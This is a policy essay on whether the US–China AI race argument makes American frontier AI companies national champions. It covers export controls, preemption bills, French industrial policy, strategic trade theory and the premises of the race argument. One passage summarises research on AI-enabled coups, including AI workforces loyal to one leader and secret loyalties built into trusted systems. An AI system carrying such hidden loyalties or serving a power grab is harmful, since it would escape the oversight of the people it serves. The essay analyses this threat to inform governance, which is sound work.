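# National champion status and the race with China as sources of AI company influence

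## Frontier AI companies, Washington and the rivalry with China

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models, which can write software, answer legal questions and work through unfamiliar problems. Most such companies are American, and their nearest competitors are Chinese. The American companies and their allies often make the race argument: the United States is racing China in AI, so the government should support its AI companies, or at least refrain from burdening them. An official who accepts this argument may come to treat one company's success as a national goal and favour that company over its rivals for that reason, which makes it a national champion.

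### The companies and their chip supplier

Five American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes Claude. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk founded xAI. Which companies belong in this group is a matter of judgement. A bill that two members of the House of Representatives drafted in June 2026 would require audits twice a year of all of them except Meta, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

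Frontier AI companies are funded mostly by private money. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that American firms planned at least $650 billion in AI-related capital spending for 2026. He also estimated that the United States hosts roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent, though he thought the Chinese figure was probably too low.

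Much of the spending goes to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run these models. According to Nvidia, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board in November 2026. Nvidia and its customers sometimes cite the rivalry with China to ask Washington for opposite policies. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on chip sales to China to protect the American lead. Nvidia, which loses sales to such limits, has argued that American leadership depends on the rest of the world, including China, building on American chips.

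### Who deals with them in government

The United States has no single AI regulator. The White House sets the direction, and in October 2026 President Trump handed its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton leads a task force that has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Its members include the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (2026), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story. Clayton told the *Journal* that the task force exists to protect the public and to keep the American lead in AI, so the same few people have to weigh one aim against the other.

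(A note on vocabulary: on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to say "artificial intelligence". Government names from that autumn onwards follow the order.)

The Commerce Department decides which American technology may go abroad. It also houses the small centre that tests new models for dangerous abilities, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer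 to the president could bring it money and standing.

The Pentagon is a customer of frontier AI companies. Froman describes an unwritten bargain in the second Trump administration's light rules, under which private firms would build the world's most powerful systems and the government would then use them for national security at scale and on its own terms. The bargain came under strain in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what the military could do with Claude.

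Congress can pass laws that bind the whole industry, and states can pass their own. California and New York already require safety reports from the largest developers, and Illinois legislators took up a similar bill in 2026.

### Export controls and preemption

An export control forbids companies to send listed goods, software or know-how to foreigners without a licence. A company applies to the Commerce Department, which can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. With each application, officials decide for or against a particular firm. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. That same week the Commerce Department extended its restrictions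 to data centres outside China where Chinese firms rent computing power.

The controls can also apply to AI models. Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute study, that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until the Commerce Department lifted the order some weeks later.

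A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides or blocks them on the same matter. For example, a draft House bill of June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

Whether preemption amounts to deregulation, as people often assume, depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would override state laws for three years but make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, which a safety group thought far too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would also override state laws, but would put a duty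 of care on AI firms and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A company under the Senate draft might well face heavier rules than it does now.

The companies' position has shifted. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* noted that they pushed for a single federal standard because, they argued, conflicting state laws would slow them down. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that if enough big states pass similar laws, the result is effectively a national standard. The leading companies can accept that outcome, and it is much easier to get than an act of Congress.

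### From China's 2017 plan to the Shenzhen talks

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since then, Americans who speak of a race have been able to cite that deadline.

The first big American restriction came on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department under President Biden required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Biden asked less of companies at home, where the leading developers made voluntary promises about safety and a 2023 executive order required companies to report on the largest training runs.

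Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed another, which made American dominance in AI the stated aim of federal policy. Vice President JD Vance repeated that message at a summit in Paris in February. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*, echoing an argument companies had already made in their submissions. The plan called for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and the export of American AI to allies.

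Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kind of incident would qualify. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still wrote "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026), its notice of the same agreement. ABC News judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit brought no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the working-level contacts were worth having.

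Four days after the summit ended, Trump gathered the heads of several technology companies at the White House to sign an accord on the safety of frontier models. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they did not settle their disputes over chips and export controls. Euronews (2026) reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

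Bessent has used talks of this kind to support the race argument, although they might seem to weaken it. During an earlier summit in 2026 he said that a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead, and after Shenzhen he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, a company that helps to keep the lead also makes the diplomacy possible, so it can still claim the government's goodwill.

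### Why lawful influence worries people

Companies in every industry seek favours from governments, but some people worry more about AI companies because of what their products may become able to do. *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025), names the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. The report argues that AI that outperforms human experts in weapons development, strategy and cyber attack would remove that check. A leader could command an AI workforce loyal to him alone, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.

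This argument concerns AI that does not yet fully exist, and no one has carried out such a coup. It also concerns open seizures of power. The summary of the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes military coups and private AI-controlled forces from a slower route, "autocratisation", in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Such leaders can do much of the damage with the powers of the office they already hold.

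A company could take a similar route without meaning to take over anything. An agency might adopt a company's model because the model is good. The staff who used to do the work by hand retire, the agency rebuilds its procedures around the product, and after a few years switching suppliers would disrupt its work for months. An official who must then decide whether to fine the company, or to write a rule it dislikes, has a reason to hesitate. Without anyone breaking a law, a company could gain power through favour and dependence that it could never seize openly. Fried argues, about war in particular, that once AI becomes critical infrastructure, a supplier's ability to withdraw it is a form of leverage, whatever the supplier intends.

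Governments can also depend on AI companies for knowledge. To regulate a model, a government has to know what it can do, and the companies know this best. The industry's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 65,000 times the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. This comparison overstates the gap in expertise, because the intelligence agencies and the military have their own experts, but the civilian officials who would write ordinary safety rules have little beyond the centre to draw on.

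A fair objection to these concerns is that lawful influence happens at least partly in the open, and voters, courts or a new administration can undo it more easily than a coup. This objection is strongest when the government can still switch to another provider. For that reason, Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

### The chain of claims

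The worry about champions and the race with China amounts to four claims, each resting on the one before:

1. The race argument turns AI companies into national champions.
2. Champion status brings them lighter rules, public money and access to officials.
3. These favours make the government dependent on the companies.
4. A dependent government can no longer discipline them, that is, hold them to general law or to the conditions of their support against their own interest.

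Each of the four claims is plausible, so it is easy to accept them all without considering how likely they are to be true together. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24 per cent chance.

The argument that the United States is in an AI race with China may not create national champions. An official can accept it and still conclude that American companies need restraint. Fear of Chinese AI led to the 2022 chip export controls, which cost Nvidia sales. The argument also supports the American AI industry as a whole, whereas a national champion is a company that the government favors over its rivals, which in this industry include other American companies.

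Companies that do get favours may get them for reasons other than the race argument. Political spending groups aligned with OpenAI and with Anthropic are putting millions of dollars into elections, on opposing sides. The Trump administration also dislikes regulation in many industries that have nothing to do with China. If a company makes the race argument in March and gets a lighter rule in June, that sequence is weak evidence that the argument led to the rule. Access is even weaker evidence, since an official can hear a company out and then decide against it.

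Favours do not necessarily make the government dependent on a company. A company that relies on federal contracts and export licences may need Washington more than Washington needs it, especially while several competitors sell similar products. The government can also come to depend on a company it has not favoured, simply because that company's product is much better than the rest. The danger of company influence would then be real, even though the race argument had not contributed to it.

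The last claim is the most strongly worded and the easiest to overstate, because governments do sue and fine suppliers they need. Dependence may only make such action slower or more expensive, or limit it to small matters. A threat is also easy to mistake for discipline. If officials get their way by threatening to ruin a company, with no general rule behind the threat, they have coerced it, and its rivals learn nothing about what the law requires of them.

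## What makes a company a national champion

Whether the race argument turns AI companies into national champions depends on the definition. A national champion is a company, state-owned or private, that a government favours over its rivals because it treats the company's success as a national goal. *Industrial Policy for National Champions* (Falck, Gollier and Woessmann, 2011) uses a wider definition that covers any firm a government supports for both political and economic reasons. That would include a shipyard that a minister keeps open to save jobs in his constituency. The narrower definition excludes the shipyard because the minister does not care whether it outcompetes its rivals.

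### French origins

The idea of a national champion comes from postwar France. In the 1960s, many French economists worried that the country's companies were too small, and senior civil servants who advised ministers and knew the big firms well came to share that worry. Under the champion strategy, the state would help one leading firm become a global player. *The Industrial Champion*, a conference paper on this history, traces the strategy to those officials and to the presidency of Georges Pompidou. *Innovation and Industrial Renewal in France in Comparative Perspective*, by Amable and Hancké, also describes the champions as firms large enough to compete on world markets.

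*Industrial Policies in France* (Cohen, 2007) calls France's method of building national champions "high-tech Colbertism", after the minister who set up royal manufactures for Louis XIV. A public agency chose a technology and a state laboratory developed it. The state then passed the results to a chosen firm, public or private, paid for the early stages of production, bought the output for its own networks and kept foreign suppliers out until the firm could sell abroad. France got its telephone equipment, high-speed trains and nuclear reactors largely in this way.

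De Gaulle's government applied the method to computers in 1966 with the Plan Calcul. The American company General Electric had bought control of France's main computer maker, Machines Bull, and the US government had held up the sale of a powerful American computer to the French nuclear programme. The French government responded by creating a new firm with private shareholders, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). It told CII to build a large scientific computer without American technology and pressed its own departments to buy CII's machines.

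Cohen argues that CII failed mainly because the state was too small a customer. The state ran the telephone network and could choose its equipment suppliers, but businesses bought most of the computers and could buy from IBM. CII's private shareholders preferred making commercial machines to making the scientific ones the government had asked for.

Concorde failed for another reason. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, and the engineers succeeded, but only the two countries' state airlines bought it. Deutch and Lester's *Making Technology Work* lists Concorde and the European computer industry among the commercial failures that people blame on industrial policy. Yet Aérospatiale, the French firm behind Concorde, also helped build the first Airbus.

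Cohen thinks the French policy worked on the whole, though he concedes that nobody knows how France would have done without it. He also noticed that champions that succeeded abroad came to see the state as a threat to their cash flow and foreign alliances, and wanted to be free of it. A government can therefore lose control of a champion because its policy succeeded.

### Other firms that governments protect or depend on

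A government may want nothing more from a state-owned firm than a reliable service, such as trains that run on time. A firm can also remain a source of national pride after it is privatised. Brazil founded the aircraft maker Embraer as a state firm in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential orders, and privatised it in 1994, according to the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009).

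A government wants its national champion to grow, which distinguishes a champion from a defence contractor, a monopolist or a bank that is too big to fail. A defence contractor sells weapons to the state, which often prefers to have two contractors bidding. A monopolist has outlasted or bought its domestic rivals, sometimes with no help from a government that would like to break it up. The government rescues a bank that is too big to fail because its collapse would cause other firms to fail too, but it would generally prefer the bank to be smaller.

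Politically connected firms are the hardest to tell apart from national champions. They get favours because of whom their owners know or fund, but both the owners and their patrons have reason to describe the favours as a national necessity. If the favours stop when the patron leaves office, they probably had little to do with foreign competition.

### Three tests

Three questions separate champions from these other firms:

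1. Does the state favour this firm over its domestic rivals?
2. Does the state justify the favour by foreign competition?
3. Would the state act to stop the firm from failing or passing into foreign ownership?

Governments can favour a company in many ways besides subsidising it. The OECD lists government orders, cheap credit, exemptions from antitrust law and mergers arranged by officials. Governments justify this favour in public, which makes the justification easy to find but also means that it proves little.

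Whether a government would rescue a firm is hypothetical until the firm gets into trouble or a bidder turns up. When an Italian company wanted the French utility Suez, the French government merged Suez with GDF, the gas company it controlled. In 2006, Spain backed a domestic bid for the electricity company Endesa to keep it from a foreign buyer, but the bid failed. *Economic Nationalism* (2007), by the EEAG, a group of academic economists, describes a run of such interventions in Europe. Intervention is stronger evidence of champion status when the buyer comes from a friendly country, because the United States would stop a Chinese company from buying many American firms that it would not save from bankruptcy.

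A company is a weaker sort of national champion if the state gives it favours in the name of foreign competition but would let it fail, because officials can still credibly threaten to withdraw their support.

### Hard cases

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, says that its employees own it through a trade union body, but formal ownership is a poor guide to its standing as a national champion. Chinese state banks lent foreign telephone companies money to buy Huawei's equipment, and did the same for ZTE, its main domestic rival.

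The evidence on rescue is much stronger, and includes two cases involving Huawei, a national champion by any reasonable definition. In December 2018, Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. China detained two Canadians days later and freed them in September 2021, on the day Meng left for home, though it denied any connection. In 2020, when American sanctions were badly hurting Huawei's phone business, a consortium backed by the Shenzhen city government bought its Honor brand.

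China's "national AI team" is a less clear case. In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies and gave each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision. The government favoured each company within its field, and the list served the State Council's plan for China to lead the world in AI. But the ministry kept adding names, and nothing suggests that it would have rescued them all. DeepSeek, whose models startled American investors in January 2025, did not exist when the ministry drew up the list.

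The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes China's approach as steering private firms. The state has so many ways to influence them that it has little need to own them, and it wants them to keep competing.

Britain allowed the sale of a possible national champion in January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, for a reported £400 million. Ministers could intervene in a takeover only on a few grounds, such as national security, and they gave no public sign of wanting to. So DeepMind was not a British champion in 2014, however good its research. A law that took effect in 2022 lets ministers review foreign purchases of AI companies, so a similar sale might go differently now.

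OpenAI comes closer to being a national champion. President Trump mentioned Chinese competition when he announced its Stargate data-centre venture at the White House in January 2025. That summer, however, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which suggests it did not favour any one of them. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that America had at least five leading developers and that others would replace one that failed. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a government stake in the company (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*), and such a stake might change the government's position on a bailout.

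Government reliance on a company is not enough to make it a national champion, as Anthropic's case shows. The Cairo Review cites reports in June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Yet the company still faced the Commerce Department's order that same month and, earlier, a dispute with the Pentagon. Officials plainly wanted the technology, but there is little evidence that they wanted it to come from Anthropic rather than OpenAI or Google.

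### Champions or a favoured industry

On this evidence, the United States favours its frontier AI industry but has no clear champion. Industrial policy usually aims to help a sector, and the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) defines it as intervention to improve the performance of key sectors of the economy. Where a country has only one company near the frontier, as France has with Mistral, favouring the industry means favouring that company. Intel is the nearest American equivalent in chip manufacturing. The Cairo Review calls it a national champion, and the US government has bought a stake in it.

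The distinction weakens as an industry becomes more concentrated. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, promised in 2023 an industrial strategy that was "not picking winners and losers". Kak and West, in *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, doubt this can work in AI, where a handful of companies hold most of the capital, talent and computing power. For example, perhaps half a dozen companies can use a rule that speeds up permits for the largest data centres, even though it is open to everyone.

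Whether the government favours a single company or a whole industry still affects how it can treat the companies. With several laboratories at the frontier, officials can punish one and expect the others to keep up with China, which may be part of why they felt able to sanction Anthropic. They cannot count on this when a rule burdens all the laboratories at once. If the race argument protects the industry as a whole, the government should therefore be more reluctant to make general rules than to punish individual companies. But a laboratory would become a national champion, without any decision in Washington, if it pulled far ahead or its rivals ran out of money.

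### The economic case: one subsidy, one market

The best-known economic argument for national champions comes from James Brander and Barbara Spencer, who showed in the 1980s that a government can sometimes raise national income by helping its own firm deter a foreign rival. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman 1987) illustrates the argument with a hypothetical case in which Boeing and Airbus must each decide whether to produce a 150-seat airliner, and the market has room for only one of them. Each firm's payoff is its profit above a normal return.

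| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing produces** | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Suppose Boeing has a head start and commits to producing first. Airbus would then lose 5 if it produced and get nothing if it didn't, so it stays out, and Boeing makes 100.

Now suppose that before Boeing commits, Europe's governments promise Airbus 10 if it produces, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would make 5 with Boeing in the market and 110 without it, so it will produce in either case. Boeing can see this, and it stays out because producing would lose it 5. Airbus makes 110, of which 10 came from European taxpayers. Europe is 100 better off, and America has lost the 100 that Boeing would have made.

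The result is striking because the subsidy is so small relative to the gain, but it depends on many assumptions. It assumes that neither America nor Europe buys the aircraft, so a firm's profit can stand for the national interest without counting the effects on airlines and passengers at home. Boeing must believe Europe's promise of a subsidy before it decides whether to produce. Europe's governments must also know how much each firm would make, and Boeing's figures are in its private forecasts. If Boeing would make 5 instead of losing 5 when both firms produce, it stays in the market whatever Airbus does. Europe then pays 10 to Airbus, which loses 5 before the subsidy, and ends up 5 worse off instead of gaining 100.

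America may answer with its own subsidy of 10. Each firm then produces and reports a profit of 5, but its country has paid 10 in subsidy, a net loss of 5. Spencer and Brander (2008), in *Strategic trade policy*, acknowledge that when more than one government intervenes, the result can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Krugman's numbers are closer to a game of chicken, because a government that is certain its rival will subsidise does better to give up the market and get nothing than to subsidise and lose 5.

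The best policy also depends on how firms compete. Krugman cites work by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman, who found that a subsidy was best for firms that compete on how much they produce, but an export tax was best for firms that compete on price. If the market has room for four or five firms, new entrants compete the profit away and the subsidy mostly lowers prices for foreign customers.

Frontier AI fits the game badly on this last point because several American companies already compete at the frontier. A subsidy to one would take business from the others as well as from Chinese firms, and America gains nothing when OpenAI's profit comes out of Google's. The game fits better if the first company to reach some level of AI will take the whole market, but the government would still have to choose which American company to subsidize. It can also be sensible for a government to back a laboratory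 at a financial loss for military reasons, but the Brander–Spencer argument does not support that choice, because profit is the only payoff in the game.

Krugman discusses a second reason for support, which applies better to an industry than to a single firm. Companies that do research cannot keep all the benefit, because rivals take their products apart and hire their staff. The knowledge is a national advantage only if it stays in the country, and it is most likely to stay where it spreads by word of mouth, as in Silicon Valley. That is a reason to have many firms in one place learning from each other.

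### The case against champions

The OECD's background paper finds weak support for each of the four assumptions behind creating champions by merger: that bigger firms are more efficient, that markets fail to produce firms that are big enough, that the firms have too little reason to merge by themselves, and that officials know which ones to combine. Many mergers did not make the companies more profitable, even though their shareholders had more information than a ministry would. In 1968 Britain subsidised a merger of its computer makers into a single champion, ICL, and Japan's Fujitsu bought control of it in 1990.

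*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) tested something closer to the choice between a champion and a favoured industry. It starts from the idea that two firms left to themselves will often move into different markets to avoid competing. If a government supports both in the same market, they stay there, and each has to become more efficient to get ahead. Supporting only one does not have this effect.

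Their data cover China's medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, about 1.5 million observations, though the main estimates leave out foreign-owned and majority state-owned firms. For each firm, they measured how evenly the government had spread its help among the other firms in the industry, excluding the firm's own share so that a government's habit of rewarding success would not distort the result. Productivity was 3.9 percentage points higher when subsidies were spread perfectly evenly than when they went to a single firm. For tax holidays, the difference was roughly 9 to 10 points. Giving more weight to younger firms tripled the estimate for subsidies, while giving more weight to bigger firms did not improve it. Contrary to one of their predictions, aiming subsidies at industries that were already competitive made no measurable difference.

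Later evidence from China is less favorable to subsidies of any sort. Marginal Revolution's *Some doubts about Chinese industrial policy* (2023) quotes a study by Lee Branstetter and co-authors of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2007 and 2018. More productive firms tended to receive less in subsidies, and firms that received subsidies tended to have slower productivity growth afterwards. Listed companies are mostly large and established, so they resemble national champions more than the typical firm in Aghion's data does.

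Neither study settles the question for AI. Aghion and colleagues measured how cheaply ordinary manufacturers made existing goods in a country that was catching up. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power in one place, so a government that divided the same money among fifty laboratories might get fifty that were all behind. The Chinese evidence is a better argument against favoring one of five leading companies than against helping an industry that has only five.

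In *Subsidizing National Champions*, Aubert, Falck and Heblich (2008) built a model in which subsidising young innovative firms, or sheltering mature ones, can be efficient when nearby firms benefit. They added that politicians may not choose the efficient policy. Falck, Gollier and Woessmann concluded from the papers in their collection that a general economic case for champions is hard to make, and that politics better explains why governments support them. If so, a company's chances of becoming a champion depend more on how much its case appeals to officials and voters than on what the country would gain.

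Cohen quotes a more sympathetic view from the economist Paul Seabright, who thinks governments are not necessarily worse than markets at picking winners, but are much worse at stopping projects that have failed. Seabright therefore considers champions better suited to aircraft than to computers, because a few large aircraft firms make a few products and need long commitments. Frontier AI has huge fixed costs, as aircraft do, but its customers are mostly private, as computer buyers were in CII's day. Kak and West put federal spending on AI contracts at only about $3.3 billion in 2022. Frontier AI products also go out of date within months, so a government that committed to one laboratory would need to be unusually willing to admit it had chosen wrongly.

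## The race argument, premise by premise

If officials choose champions for political reasons more than economic ones, a great deal depends on what the companies tell them. Frontier AI companies often tell them that America is in a race with China. Spelled out, the race argument has five premises:

1. Leadership in AI decides national power.
2. China is running the same race.
3. These companies' lead is the country's lead.
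4. Regulation would slow the companies appreciably.
5. The delay would cost the country more than the rule is worth.

Hardly anyone states all five premises. A chief executive who tells senators that a bill would help China leaves them to fill in the rest. To win public money, he has to persuade officials of the premises about national power, China and his own company's part in the lead. Getting rid of a rule also requires showing that it would delay his company and that the delay would do too much harm.

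### Who has made the argument, and for what

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was an early user of the race argument. In 2017, while seeking billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, he reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The *New Yorker* reported this, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it, along with one official's later conclusion that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The story is second-hand, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who both study Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China years later that they saw no sign of such a project.

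Mark Zuckerberg made the argument to the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition. His prepared notes also included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case anyone proposed it. So the argument was in use against privacy and antitrust rules before most of today's frontier AI companies had a product.

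Later users of the race argument turned it against AI rules. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, by then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

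The fullest written version of the argument is the 15-page submission that OpenAI (2025) sent to the White House science office in March 2025, when the office was collecting ideas for the AI Action Plan. It refers to China, the PRC or the Chinese Communist Party 36 times. OpenAI asked for five things and justified each by pointing to China.

| What OpenAI asked for | How it brought in China |
|---|---|
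| Protection from state AI laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with Washington | States can enforce their laws more easily on American firms than on Chinese ones |
| Export rules that open more countries to American AI | China will push those countries to build on its systems instead |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the works anyway |
| Public credit, guarantees and faster permits for data centres | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that the Communist Party backs |
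| Faster government purchasing of AI | China has ambitious targets for AI in its own administration and military |

China matters more to some of these requests than to others. The copyright argument depends entirely on China. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers can use all the data and American ones cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". On government purchasing, OpenAI mentions China only in the summary. In the detailed pages, it complains that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, while commercial approval takes one to three, which would be a good reason to speed up federal approval even without competition from China.

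In fairness, OpenAI was responding to an administration that had already made American dominance its stated aim, so any respondent would have written about leadership. Just Security lists think tanks, trade associations and a news publishers' group among the other respondents. Google told the same office that America was in a global competition and that policy would decide the outcome, and Anthropic asked it to remove barriers to rapid deployment. When the plan came out, OpenAI (2025) praised it for recognising that the country's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

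### Chips: one argument, two policies

Anthropic and Nvidia both say America must stay ahead in AI, but they want opposite policies on chip exports to China. They disagree because they mean different things by "ahead."

For Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, winning the race means having the most capable models. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Chips are the input China finds hardest to replace, so denying them is the obvious way to hold it back. In a 2024 essay, he described an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and then offer AI's economic benefits to countries that moved towards democracy.

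Nvidia defines winning the race as having the largest share of the world's market. It has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Sacks took much the same view. He argued that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own chips if they build on American ones, and that America wins when the world runs on its technology.

Each policy suits the company that proposes it. Anthropic buys chips and competes with the Chinese laboratories that want them, while Nvidia expected new limits in 2025 to reduce its sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. Neither company is wrong just because it stands to gain, but officials learn very little from hearing that "beating China" requires a certain policy until they ask what winning would mean.

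The evidence on the controls does not settle the dispute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. It also notes that DeepSeek built R1 with the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the earlier limits. Opponents cite R1 as proof that the controls failed. Supporters can answer that the limits were loose enough to allow the H800. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

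American policy has followed both versions in turn. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials' concern shifted in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular, which led to the chip controls of October 2022. The Trump administration kept the language of a race but put more weight on exports. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see its decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. An official who thinks a few weeks of safety testing would give up too much of the American lead ought to be able to explain why selling China better chips is an acceptable risk to that lead.

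### AI leadership and national power

The strongest form of the claim about national power is that the country leading in AI could gain military dominance as well as an economic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and sets out its steps. AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves. The country with the best systems then improves them fastest, so its lead grows. It uses them to develop cyber weapons, drones and missile defences that its rivals cannot match, until it could disarm them with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress speeds up in this way, because a few months might separate systems at roughly human level from systems far beyond it.

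Other experts expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state overwhelm the rest. If they are right, a few months' lead in AI matters about as much as the same lead in any other important industry.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor in China, disputes the idea that a lead can last. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7 per cent, even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, published research and workers who take their knowledge to new employers.

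His figures end at a point that favors his case. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between downloadable models and the best closed ones was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out. More importantly, China caught up while people still did most AI research. According to the dominance doctrine, catching up will become harder once AI does the research, and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think that AI coding agents may already be an early stage of that shift. Ó hÉigeartaigh, probably the race argument's best-known critic, concedes that the leader's advantage could at some point become permanent.

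Even then, a rival could steal the models, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that superintelligent AI would struggle to defeat. The claim about national power is a forecast about systems nobody has yet built, and the record of the past three years can neither prove nor disprove it.

### What China is aiming at

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the United States and China are rivals in AI, but he objects to the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it. He describes that story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Loke argue that the existing race to AGI is among American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify themselves.

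China's published plans mostly support him. Its AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for national AI policy, aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI would need a body to learn from the physical world.

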